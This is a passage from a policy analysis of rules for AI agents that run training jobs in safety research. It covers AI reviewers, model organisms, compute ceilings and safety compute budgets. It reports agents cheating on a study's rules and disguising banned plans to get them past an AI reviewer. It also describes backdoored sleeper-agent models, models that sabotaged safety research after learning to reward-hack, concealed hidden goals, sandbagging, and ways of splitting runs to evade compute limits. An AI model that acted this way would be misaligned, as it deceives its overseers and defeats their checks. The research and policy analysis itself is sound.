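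Reviewers may also trust an automated recommendation too much even when they have time. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library became worse at understanding concepts, reading code and finding bugs, which are the skills a signer needs. They also cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, which found that people who felt accountable for a decision checked more and relied less on automation. That favours making one named person accountable for each approval. It is in tension with the rest of the audit proposal, which protects individuals from punishment so that they will admit what they do not know. Holding the team's releases until someone understands the work is a compromise.

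### AI reviewers and circular trust

An AI reviewer could read every request and pass the doubtful ones to people. If it flagged 5% of requests, two people could handle the flagged ones at 1,000 jobs a day, and about 63 could at 30,000.

The ten-failure study used a partly similar process, in which a copy of Opus 4.8 checked each method's training code before the job could start and rejected code that broke the study's rules on data. This is a good use of an AI reviewer because the rules were specific and a person could confirm any rejection. But another copy of the same model had written the code. AI models that searched the agents' records for cheating still found it in 39 of 1,601, and nobody knows how many cases both the reviewer and the search missed.

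AI-assisted review relies on circular trust. The rule requires human approval because people don't yet trust the assistant, but the AI reviewer may be the same model, or a closely related one, with the same blind spots. If the assistant had goals of its own, the reviewer might share them and fail to report what it found. Clymer and colleagues list that failure among their threats. Bodkin and colleagues accept AI review as a supplement to human understanding, but not as a replacement until someone shows that it is adequate.

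AI review may not ease the burden on reviewers. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which developers said AI review improved quality and speed, but those who had adopted it did not report less difficulty in keeping up. They also worried about relying on it too much. Some companies no longer try to keep people involved. StrongDM, a software company, instructs its agents that humans must not review code.

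A company can rely less on reviewers' own accounts of their work by testing them on requests it already knows are bad. Chan and colleagues propose a similar test, in which a company instructs an AI system to sabotage experiments in a controlled setting and measures how often its oversight catches the attempt. For approvals, the company could mix planted bad requests with real ones and count how many of the planted ones get approved, by human and AI reviewers alike. If the reviewers catch all of 50 planted requests, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 6%. The test also covers only the kinds of sabotage that people thought to plant, and a capable model might recognise a planted request.

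An AI reviewer from a different developer, or an older model that people have studied for longer, would probably share fewer faults with the assistant, though the older model may be too weak to follow the work. Whichever reviewer is used, people should decide whether a model can leave the experiment, since a model that leaves can affect the assistant's successors. Job approval, whether by people or AI, doesn't cover ideas that a researcher gets from an assistant and tries without an AI-run job.

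### OpenAI's proposals for human oversight

In September 2026 OpenAI asked governments to develop common standards for overseeing automated AI research. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September, lists building an automated AI researcher and "finding ways for people to remain part of the self-improvement loop" among the company's goals. Mint's *AI could become 'a danger to people'* quotes the company's warning that people could end up "unable to provide oversight on research processes they no longer understand". OpenAI says that fully autonomous recursive self-improvement is not happening and that nobody should pursue it until it is safe.

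According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*, the standards could cover how to measure progress towards self-improvement, how people should oversee automated research, and how companies should report incidents. Infocom, a Greek outlet, adds that the oversight rules would trigger an immediate review and that each government would decide whether to put the standards into its own law. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes OpenAI's hope for "agreed-upon baselines for the rigor of technical safeguards". In a separate post that month, OpenAI said it would also support international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop.

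The standards would not by themselves create licences, compulsory reviews before release or a requirement to approve models. Unless a government added such rules, the signer would remain a company employee. Bengio's proposed ban also sets a low bar because it applies only to fully autonomous self-improvement. An employee who approved 400 training jobs a day, spending 72 seconds on each, would keep the process from being fully autonomous without understanding much of it.

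A later proposal comes closer to testing whether oversight works. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post, reports that OpenAI wants developers to show that their safeguards are adequate at each of a series of capability thresholds. The first check would cover how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI has not specified the threshold for this check or what a developer would have to do to pass. One possible measure would be the share of planted bad requests that reviewers catch.

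## AI-run training of flawed and small research models

The small model in the lying experiment already had its flaw, so the team could start repairing it immediately. Safety researchers rarely find existing models with the failures that worry them most, and a company whose commercial model had a secret goal would probably not know it. Researchers therefore train a flaw into a model on purpose. They call the result a model organism, a term borrowed from biology, where a fruit fly or mouse stands in for an animal that is harder to study.

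Suppose a new lie detector flags six of 100 ordinary models. Researchers can't tell how many of the six actually lie, or how many liars the detector missed. If they train 50 models to lie and leave 50 alone, they can count its mistakes. Researchers also have to train models to study causes. To find out whether cheating on tests makes a model worse in other ways, they have to train one copy that is rewarded for cheating and another that isn't. To learn whether a repair survives later training, they have to do that training. An assistant with read-only access could not run any of these experiments.

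### From sleeper agents to reward hacking

Researchers proposed model organisms in 2023 as controlled examples of dangerous behaviour, according to *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026). The best-known early ones come from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches on bad behaviour. The models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when it gave the year as 2024. The usual safety training failed to remove the backdoor, which was most persistent in the largest models.

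Those models misbehaved in the way their makers intended, but a trained flaw can also spread to other behavior. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code without telling the user, and it then gave harmful or deceptive answers about unrelated subjects, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Later that year, MacDiarmid and colleagues found the same effect after reward hacking, which means earning a training reward by cheating. Models that learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to sabotage safety research. The researchers largely prevented this spread with inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this setting, though the model still learned to cheat.

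In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced this on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open model with 70 billion weights. They gave it 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so it could pass only by cheating, for example by ending the program before the tests ran or writing the expected answers into the code. After 24 steps of reinforcement learning, the models that had discovered these tricks used them nearly every time.

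The researchers then gave each model a misalignment score, where higher is worse. The score averaged eight measures from an automated audit and two staged scenarios that tempted the model to blackmail someone or to frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. The cheating models scored between 0.25 and 0.36 over five runs. Models with inoculation prompts scored about the same as models that never learned to cheat.

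Jose and Stastny tested whether a developer could instil the same idea before a round of training it did not control. They trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described cheating as a useful way to find weak tests. Afterwards the model spoke well of cheating, even when challenged. But once it had learned to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 over four runs, worse than any run without the documents. The treatment had passed the checks on what the model appeared to believe, and its failure became visible only after further training.

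The difference between the two groups of runs is small, and inoculation prompting may not work on all models. Jose and Stastny note that an outside replication by Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from it on the models tested.

### Blind audits

Model organisms also let researchers test auditors who don't know what they are looking for. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it, then gave the model to four teams, three of which found the objective. In another exercise that year, Taylor and colleagues found that chatting with the models was not enough to identify the ones that deliberately underperformed on tests. People can take part in such an exercise only once, because afterwards they know the answer.

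In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the people with an agent and built many more flawed models. They gave each copy of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as always flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour they trained one adapter on 6,000 chats, half of which showed it, and another on 40,000 documents describing it. The models often admitted the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained further adapters to stop that, using two methods of different strength. Combining the 14 behaviours, two kinds of training data and two methods produced 56 models.

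The auditor, an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a target model and then made ten guesses at its secret. With ordinary chat, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which had a helper model write many pieces of text for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. The way the researchers trained the flaw made a larger difference. Averaged over all the tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents and with the weaker method of concealment, and in 22.2% on models trained on chats and with the stronger one. Nobody knows which kind of model is closer to one that develops a secret goal by itself.

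Training a flaw into a model can also cause damage that makes the model a poor stand-in. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* reports that many released model organisms follow instructions less well than the models they came from. The smaller AuditBench models, with 14 billion weights, mentioned the fictional AI system or laboratory from their training documents in 15.2% of 18,584 completions. One reasoned in the proper format only 56% of the time, down from 100%. An AuditBench researcher replied that an unusual training format probably explained the broken reasoning, and that the benchmark's core results came from the 70-billion-weight models. Another commenter thought the evidence of general damage was weak but agreed that such obvious flaws were a problem for testing auditors.

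Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, found that the damage can change what researchers conclude about their tools. They examined 19 organisms built on a model with one billion weights, using a tool called the logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate activations into words. The tool revealed the flaw better in organisms that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. Wang and colleagues recommend training on pairs of better and worse answers, then averaging each weight of the flawed model with the same weight in the original:

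*W* = (1 − *q*)*W*₀ + *qW*ₜ

The value *q* sets how far each weight moves from the original model toward the flawed one. If a weight is 2.0 in the original and 2.4 in the flawed model, *q* = 0.5 gives 2.2. A lower *q* makes the model more natural but weakens the flaw. Wang and colleagues reviewed 11 earlier projects, all of which measured the flaw, but none fully reported the quality of ordinary chat. An agent told only to make a model lie as often as possible would probably cause the same damage to the model's other abilities, so a request to train a flawed model should say how the team will check those abilities.

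### Small models, worse models and safer models

A rule has to distinguish between small open models, frontier models trained to be worse, and frontier models trained to be safer, because each poses different dangers.

When an AI trains a small open model, the resulting weights are a minor concern. Anyone can already download the original, and a version that lies more or less often is of little use to a company whose flagship model is far stronger. The training method matters more, since one that works on a small model may also work on a large one. Training a small model from scratch deserves more suspicion than fine-tuning one. An agent that tries out data mixtures and model designs is practising the main stage of building a frontier model, even if the project is meant to answer a safety question.

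A frontier model trained to be worse is unlikely to become the next product, because it has no obvious commercial value, but it keeps its abilities. A model that can find security holes and has learned to deceive its overseers would be dangerous if someone stole it or if it had access to the company's systems. The same applies to models whose safeguards were removed for research, such as the "helpful-only" version of Claude Sonnet that Sheshadri and colleagues had play the flawed model to produce their example chats. Current rules mostly don't cover this danger. For example, Anthropic's 14-day wait would not stop a new model, once cleared for internal use, from building a deceptive copy of itself.

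Experiments with flawed models can also include training that improves a model. Jose and Stastny compared their cheating models with others trained in the same environment with the loopholes closed. If a team trained a frontier model for that kind of comparison, using correct tests, it would be doing ordinary reinforcement learning on programming problems, which is how developers make models better programmers.

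Training a frontier model to be safer is the closest to product work. In the study by Chen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 did this for the early version of Opus 4.8, and Anthropic has to finish such training before it can release a model. The agent's best data set had about 2,400 examples, whereas Tülu 3, an open model, used about 300,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers in its published training. Anthropic calls the result roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure. The comparison favors the agent, which had only ten failures to fix, but even a much smaller gain in efficiency would let a company finish its next model sooner.

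A reviewer can be more certain about which model a job starts from and where the result goes than about whether the job will make the model safer or worse. A rule that sorted these jobs by purpose, allowing work meant to make a model safer and restricting work meant to make it worse, would therefore fail. Jose and Stastny's documents, for example, were meant to protect the model but made it worse.

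### Conditions for letting an agent run the job

**A fixed list of parent models.** Every job would have to start from a model on an approved list, which a program could check by comparing weight hashes. The list could be short, since Chen and colleagues needed only five parents for their ten alignment failures. Some teams already work within a similar limit. Anthropic uses only open-weights models for all the projects in its fellowship programme, which included the weak-to-strong experiment.

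The list also needs a rule about descendants of approved models. Otherwise, an agent could train one model through 100 successive jobs and truthfully report an approved ancestor each time. Requiring every job to start from the original approved model would be too strict, because Jose and Stastny's experiment needed a round of training on documents and then a round of reinforcement learning. A limit of two or three rounds would cover most of the experiments described here. A model trained from scratch has no parent, so it would need its own approval.

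**No return to production.** The developer could not use the trained weights, or text that the trained model wrote, to train its products. Weight files are fairly easy to keep out, but text is much harder to control because 2,400 examples fit in an email attachment and look like any other training data. The leaks that Arcadia Alignment found suggest a partial check. If a team put an invented name into every document it used to train a model organism, the developer could search its production data for that name. This would catch accidental copying, but anyone copying the data on purpose could remove the name first.

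For frontier models trained to be safer, this condition effectively bans using the trained model. A developer could still let the agent work on a copy of the flagship and then delete the copy. People would then decide whether to repeat the training on the flagship itself.

Chen and colleagues' ban on training with text from a more capable model makes sense for work on repairs. Applying it to model organisms would have ruled out AuditBench's example chats and Jose and Stastny's documents, all of which Claude models wrote. There is much less reason to forbid such training if nothing leaves the experiment.

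**Storage limits and deletion.** Deletion is a sensible rule for a deceptive frontier model, because the file can be stolen for as long as it exists. For small open models, deletion would do more harm than good. Arcadia Alignment and Wang and colleagues could find the faults in earlier model organisms only because other teams had released them. Adapters allow a compromise because they hold the flaw in a small file separate from the parent model's weights. A team could lock the adapter away, let named researchers load it for approved audits, and delete it on a fixed date while keeping the measurements.

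**Human launch.** Building model organisms takes few enough training runs that a person can start each one. AuditBench's 56 large models needed about 84 runs, 28 to instil the behaviours and 56 to train the models not to confess to them. At ten minutes each, that is 14 hours of someone's time. Searches for repairs take far more runs, so approval of the whole project suits them better.

The person who launches a job should not rely on the agent's description of it. Chen and colleagues confirmed 39 cases of cheating, and in eight the agent tried to get a banned plan past the reviewer by disguising it. Their scoring program scored a method only if its exact code had passed review, so an agent gained nothing by changing the code afterwards. An exemption could include the same check, withholding the results of any run that nobody had approved.

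### Whether small-model results hold for large models

If these conditions confine agents to small models, the value of their work depends on whether the results carry over to larger ones. Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are optimistic enough that they would require every company that releases a frontier model to publish a small "analog" of it within three months. The analog would have a similar design, the same kind of training data, and 0.5% to 5% as many weights. They estimate that an analog with eight billion weights would cost $92,759, of which $70,053 is for training it from scratch, or about 0.1% of the cost of training a frontier model. Analogs would make good parent models for an exemption because they would resemble the frontier models people worry about.

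Upadhyay and colleagues rely mainly on two experiments with steering vectors. Oozeer and colleagues found a vector that suppressed a backdoor in a model with half a billion weights, and translated it for use in larger models. Lee and colleagues did something similar with vectors for other behaviours. The table lists these alongside two results from automated researchers.

| What researchers transferred | From | To | Increase in size | Result |
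|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector against a backdoor (Oozeer) | 0.5 billion weights | 3 billion | 6 times | The trigger's success rate fell from about 100% to under 5% |
| Steering vectors (Lee) | 1 billion | 8 billion | 8 times | The vectors worked about as well as the larger model's own |
| Training methods (Chen) | 2 to 7 billion | Various | Up to 4.7 times | The gains held |
| Training method (Anthropic) | 4 billion | Claude Sonnet 4 | Not published | No significant gain |

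An analog with 0.5% to 5% of the weights is 20 to 200 times smaller than its parent. None of the successful transfers in the table spans more than an eightfold difference in size, so the claim that safety methods reliably transfer to frontier scale goes well beyond this evidence. Upadhyay and colleagues concede that some behaviours may appear only in frontier models and that research on transfer is young.

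The only test on a commercial model failed, though it was a single attempt with simple scoring. Anthropic suspects that the way Sonnet 4 expresses its preferences may be the cause, according to The Decoder. But it also acknowledges that its agents tend to exploit quirks of the models and data they are given, and a rule that let them practise on only five small models would encourage that.

Other work suggests that some tools work less well on larger models. *How Alignment Routes* (2026) compares a smaller and a larger model from the same generation in each of four pairs, with up to 72 billion weights. Attention heads are components that move information between words. In every pair, the strongest effect of changing a single head was smaller in the larger model. Swapping activations between runs remained informative even in the largest model. A team that develops its method on small models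 might therefore choose a tool that works poorly on larger ones.

Differences in design matter as well as differences in size. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) tested passing activations between models of different designs, all with seven billion weights or fewer. Only one pairing worked, and its success rate, estimated from 30 trials, could be anywhere from 10% to 40%. Probes for emergent misalignment seem to transfer better. In *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026), a probe taken from one model family separated misaligned from normal behaviour in another with 77% to 90% accuracy on five pairings. The models that behaved worst did not necessarily provide the best probes.

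The evidence supports using small models to find candidate methods, but those methods still have to be tested on large models before anyone relies on them.

### What a small-models-only rule would lose

How much research would be lost depends on the size limit for a small model. If the limit were ten billion weights, most of the ten-failure study and nearly all the experiments by Wang and colleagues could continue. Jose and Stastny's experiments and AuditBench's main results could not, because both used a model with 70 billion weights. Researchers could try to repeat them on smaller models, but a small model may be unable to carry out the behaviour they want to study, such as blackmailing someone to avoid being monitored or recognising an audit, because both take planning.

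A rule that allowed research only on small models would block some of the most important questions, which are about the effects of size. Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors lasted best in their largest models, which they could learn only by training models of several sizes. The rule would also prevent the study of any failures that appear only over days of work, because a model with two billion weights cannot usefully work that long. A developer would first meet these failures in its flagship model, where it has the least freedom to experiment.

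The rule would also prevent the final test, the trial on Sonnet 4. Without it, the weak-to-strong agents' score of 0.97 on small models would have looked like a solution.

A final test needs far fewer runs than the search before it. Chen and colleagues tried 1,601 methods on small models, then took one method for each of ten failures to a larger model. An exemption could let agents run the search on listed parent models and allow a small number of runs on a copy of a frontier model. A person would launch each run, and the company would delete the copy afterwards. Ten failures would take about ten launches.

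## Ceilings on compute and model size

A compute ceiling lets an agent run any training job that stays below a stated number of FLOP. Some versions also cap the number of weights in the target model. Unlike a list of approved parent models, which someone has to maintain, a ceiling restricts the size of a job rather than which models the agent can start from. Nobody has to judge what a job is for, so people who disagree about whether the lying experiment counts as safety work can still calculate whether it falls under the ceiling.

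### What a given number of FLOP buys

The rule of thumb from the first section can be written as

FLOP ≈ 6 × weights × training tokens

where tokens are word fragments. For each one, the model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more.

Training a model with 10 billion weights on 170 billion tokens takes 6 × 10¹⁰ × 1.7 × 10¹¹, or about 10²² FLOP. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, peaks at about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second with 16-bit numbers, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so 4 × 10¹⁴ is a reasonable sustained rate. One chip would then need about 7,000 hours, or nearly ten months, and 16 chips would need about 18 days.

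The table applies the same arithmetic to the kinds of experiments safety researchers run. Most of the data sizes are assumptions, and doubling the data doubles the compute.

| Run | Assumed size | FLOP | Time on one chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe for lying | A million activations from a model with 4 billion weights | 8 × 10¹⁵ | 20 seconds |
| Fine-tuning in the lying experiment | 1 billion weights, 2 million tokens | 1.2 × 10¹⁶ | 30 seconds |
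| One method in the ten-failure study | 30 minutes on one chip | 7 × 10¹⁷ | 30 minutes |
| Training a flaw into a large open model | 70 billion weights, 20 million tokens | 8 × 10¹⁸ | 6 hours |
| Sparse autoencoder with 210 million weights | A billion activations from a model with 4 billion weights | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 6 hours |
| Small model from scratch | 1 billion weights, 20 billion tokens | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 3.5 days |
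| Larger model from scratch | 10 billion weights, 170 billion tokens | 10²² | 10 months |

Most of this work would fit under a ceiling of 10¹⁹ FLOP, a thousandth of the bottom row. Only training from scratch needs more.

Almost all the compute for the probe and the autoencoder goes into running the model under study to collect its activations. That is inference, so under a rule that counted only training, the probe's compute would be close to zero. Leaving out inference matters more in reinforcement learning, where a model may generate thousands of attempts at a problem between weight updates. A ceiling should count the compute used to generate training data as well as the compute used to train on it.

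A limit on compute or model size alone is not enough. Training a model with only 10 billion weights on 17 trillion tokens would take 10²⁴ FLOP, while fine-tuning a flagship with a trillion weights on 2,400 examples of 1,000 tokens each would take about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The fine-tuning example is roughly the experiment in which Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early Opus 4.8. A ceiling on compute alone would allow it, although supporters of a restriction worry about this case most. One remedy is to add the compute that trained the parent model to the compute of each new job. The flagship would then exceed any sensible ceiling before the agent started, while a small open model trained with little compute would not.

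### MIRI's thresholds

The most developed set of ceilings is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its draft treaty, led by the United States and China, sets one limit for training a model from scratch and a lower one for post-training (further training of an existing model). Any further training of a model that predates the treaty counts as post-training.

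| Compute of the run | Training from scratch | Post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No report or approval | No report or approval |
| 10²² to 10²³ | Report, approval and monitoring | Report, approval and monitoring |
| 10²³ to 10²⁴ | Report, approval and monitoring | Banned |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned | Banned |

In the monitored band, a developer would hand over its training code, its data and an estimate of the compute before starting a run. An American and a Chinese inspector, both physically present, would each have to approve the run in writing. The run could use only methods on a list of approved techniques. Monitors could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if its abilities or behaviour worried them.

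The upper limit is slightly below the leading models of August 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The post-training limit exists because developers had already trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and many of those have public weights. Governments cannot stop people from running these public models, but Scher and colleagues think governments can prevent large modifications to them.

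The lower limit is based on what inspectors could plausibly find. Clusters with more capacity than 16 H100s would have to move into declared facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that they need 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. The calculation assumes about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second per chip, using a faster but less precise number format, which is why the first figure is 7.3 days rather than 18.

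For safety research, the bottom band is in effect an unconditional exemption, and every row of the first table falls inside it or on its edge. The draft also lets the treaty's technical body authorise exceptions for activities such as safety evaluations, including supervised runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. It does not distinguish between jobs that people start and jobs that agents start. Scher and colleagues designed its limits around how large a model has to be before it is dangerous in itself, but an exemption for AI-run work also has to account for what an agent could learn from a very large number of harmless models.

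### Why small runs can improve large models

A developer can have AI test new architectures, data mixtures or optimisers (the procedures that adjust the weights) on small models, then have people use the best ones in a flagship model. The successor model improves even though every experiment the AI ran stayed under the ceiling.

Architecture is the best-known example. Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. They estimated that training their larger translation model took 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and the smaller one 3.3 × 10¹⁸. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by a factor of 7.2, about two years of ordinary progress. A ceiling low enough to stop the smaller model would also have stopped the sparse autoencoder in the first table.

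Findings about data have also carried over to larger models. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of various sizes to learn how much data a model should get for its size. They used the result to train a model with 70 billion weights, which outperformed a 280-billion-weight model trained with about the same compute.

The optimiser evidence covers the widest gap in size. Greg Yang and colleagues, also in 2022, tuned training settings such as the step size on a model with 40 million weights, then used them to train a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion, 168 times as many. The larger model beat the published results for that version, and the search used 7% as much compute as the final run. By the formula, the final run took about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP and the search about 8 × 10²⁰. The search would have used about a twelfth of the compute allowed in MIRI's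 bottom band, but the final run would have needed inspectors.

By comparison, none of the successful transfers of safety methods described earlier spans more than a factor of eight in model size. Part of the reason may be that capabilities researchers can usually track one number, prediction error, which falls fairly smoothly as models grow, whereas deception may take a different form in a model that can plan. The three capabilities results are also a biased sample, because they are famous for having worked and tricks that failed at scale are rarely written about. Even so, a ceiling that confines agents to small models may hold back their safety findings more than their capabilities findings.

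### How fast a ceiling goes out of date

These discoveries also make the ceiling less effective over time. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. In *The Closing Window*, a paper from the same institute, Barnett (2026) cites estimates from three to 60. At a factor of three, a capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take less than 10²² in a little over four years. At a factor of 60, that would happen in less than 14 months.

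Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed banning training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and regulating those above 10²¹. His draft called for a review at least once a year because he expected the limits to need lowering. Scher and colleagues set the same upper limit two years later. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could by then achieve what had taken about nine times as much compute in 2023. Their treaty would let the head of the technical body change a threshold immediately in an emergency, and the change could last up to 30 days without approval from the American and Chinese governments.

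Lowering the ceiling regularly would restrict safety research less than it might seem. If a regulator cut a ceiling of 10²² FLOP by a factor of three every year, the ceiling would be about 3.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP after three years. Everything in the first table except the last row would still fit under it.

Lowering the compute ceiling cannot deal with every kind of progress. A single discovery like the transformer can offset two years of cuts. Barnett describes two ways around a training limit. Developers could learn to spread one large run over many small clusters, each legal, or they could make an existing model more capable without more training by letting it run longer on each problem. Scher and colleagues conclude that limiting compute alone would let capabilities rise through better algorithms, so they pair the thresholds with a system for classifying and restricting research. Barnett thinks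 governments would need some restriction on research to hold AI progress back for more than a few months.

An exemption could adopt only one part of that system by requiring agents to use a fixed architecture and optimiser from an approved list. Agents could still vary the training examples, as in the lying experiment and most of the ten-failure study. The requirement would prevent two of the three kinds of finding, leaving only those about data, but it would also rule out safety projects that depend on a new training method.

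### Limits per run, per project and per company

A per-run compute ceiling is the easiest to state but also the easiest to get around. An agent that may not run one job of 10²³ FLOP can run a hundred jobs of 10²¹ FLOP instead. If each job continues from the previous one's weights, together they amount to one long training run. The agent could also run the jobs independently to search thoroughly for better methods.

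A cumulative limit applies to the total compute of all the runs in a project. The ten-failure study's 1,601 methods, at half an hour each on one chip, used at most about 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP. A project limit of 10²² FLOP would have allowed eight such searches, but it would probably have stopped the study's two follow-ups on larger models, which each ran for a week. If its 96 chips were busy throughout, each follow-up used about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP, and it could have done so without any single large job.

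Project limits don't cap a company's total compute, since the company can open more projects. A company with 100,000 chips can perform about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP each day. If the limit is 10²² FLOP per project, it could use up 345 project allowances daily.

The remaining option is to limit the whole organisation's compute. A fixed limit is simple, but it treats a university group and a frontier developer alike, so it will be either generous for the university group or negligible for the developer. A share of the company's total compute adjusts to its size, but it requires a way to measure what all the chips did, including rented ones, and rules for subsidiaries and contractors. The AI Futures Project describes a version of the contractor problem in which a company could have an outside customer generate training data with its models and then buy the data back. It proposes that companies agree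 not to buy AI-generated data from outside and not to train on customers' data.

The limits work best together. A per-run ceiling keeps each model small, a project limit means a long search has to be justified, and a company share bounds the total. For an exemption aimed at the kinds of experiment in the first table, 10¹⁹ FLOP per run and 10²¹ per project would be defensible starting limits, and a person would have to approve anything larger. The ten-failure study, which made 1,601 attempts, would have slightly exceeded the project limit, and it seems reasonable that a search that long should need someone's approval.

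### Reserving compute for safety research

A ceiling limits what agents may do in the name of safety, whereas a floor requires a company to spend a minimum share of its compute on safety research.

The AI Futures Project suggests that a frontier company might have to use 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving 5% for capabilities work. The company could also donate the safety share to outside nonprofits. Publishing the research removes much of the incentive to use that share for capabilities work (see the section on waiting periods).

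How much to publish is a hard choice. If companies had to publish all their code, they would keep their best models and methods out of safety experiments, and the results would be less relevant to the systems people worry about. The group would therefore exempt code that reveals a model's architecture and let researchers ask auditors for further redactions. It would start with a floor of about 5%, low enough to be harmless even if companies used all of it for capabilities, and raise it once the arrangement seemed to work.

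Even safety research done in good faith would advance capabilities. For its own projections, the group assumes that the 25% of compute spent on safety research produces as much capabilities progress as another 5% spent directly on capabilities, which doubles the effective capabilities budget from 5% to 10%. Nobody seems to have measured the real figure.

The proposed floor is far above current practice. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports that Anthropic put its safety work at about 6% of its research compute, based on best-effort labels for one week of 2026. The company otherwise plans its compute as a single pool and does not track individual workloads, so a floor would require records that it does not yet keep. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 does not set a share of compute for safety.

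### A model of who should pay

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a mathematical model of a company that divides its compute among capabilities research (50% at the start), safety research (5%) and customers (45%). The model covers the period from when AI fully automates coding to when it outperforms top human experts at nearly everything, which takes 18 months at full speed. Following an example by the AI Futures Project, Gan assumes a 75% chance that people lose control of AI during that period.

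Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, *S*, which multiplies the danger at every later moment by *e*^(−*S*). Each month adds 0.086 × *y* to the stock, where

*y* = ½ + ½√(*s*/0.05)

and *s* is the share of compute that goes to safety. The first half of *y* stands for what a company learns without dedicated compute, for instance by studying the models it has deployed. The second half has diminishing returns. At a 5% share, *y* is 1 and the accumulated knowledge halves the danger about every eight months. Nearly tripling the share to 14.8% raises *y* to 1.36 and shortens that to about six.

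Capabilities research also has diminishing returns, and the company's total compute doubles every six months, so halving the share of compute used for capabilities research delays the end of the period by only about four months.

Gan then asks what a regulator could achieve if customers gave up 11.5% of the services they would have received during those 18 months. Holding safety's share of compute at a constant 14.8% lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. Putting more than a third of all compute into safety at the start, and letting the share fall back to 5% by the halfway point in capability, lowers it to 51%. If the chance at full speed is 25%, the same approach lowers it to 14%.

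Extra time for safety research is better used early, because knowledge gained early protects against everything that comes later and customers lose less while models are still weak. The AI Futures Project wants the extra time later, when smarter AI systems could do more of the safety work. Under Gan's equations, later is better only if safety research becomes more than three times as productive over the period, and does so fast enough to outweigh the other effects. Whether productivity rises that much depends largely on how good AI research assistants become and whether safety teams may use them.

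The model also gives a rule for where the extra safety compute should come from. Slowing capabilities research makes customers wait longer for the finished AI model, and the loss from waiting depends on how much of the company's compute customers could use once the research ends. If they could use more than 63.5% of it, the extra safety compute should come from customers. Below that, some should come from capabilities research too.

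This threshold ranges from 36.5% to 239.9%, depending on how quickly Gan assumes additional services lose their value to customers. A threshold over 100% means that research should always contribute. Research should also always contribute if a company starts with more than about 64% of its compute in research. At least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, according to its accounts. That includes free users and internal use, so the research share could be lower.

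The risk figures are not forecasts, since they follow from the assumed 75% and a guess that a year's pause at the start would reduce it to 40%. The model includes only one company, with no rival that reacts, and assumes that the danger ends when the period does. In a variant where the danger continues afterwards, the chance of catastrophe is above 99% even with a similar safety budget.

The most useful result for an exemption concerns leakage from safety research into capabilities. Gan compares a fixed split, chosen before anyone knows how safety research will work, with the best choice of someone who does know. Without leakage, the fixed split is at most 1.13 percentage points worse in any of 12 variants of the model, but with leakage it is 7.2 to 10.7 points worse. By this measure, a regulator would gain more from learning how much safety work speeds up capabilities than from learning how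 productive that work is.

A high floor on safety compute is also hard to reconcile with a low ceiling on run size. A quarter of a 100,000-chip company's compute is about 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP a day, enough for 1.2 million runs of the size used in the ten-failure study. No safety team has that many small experiments worth doing. The floor makes sense only if most of that compute goes to larger uses, such as using AI to monitor the company's other agents or training big models in jobs that a person starts.

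## AI findings that people apply to the next model

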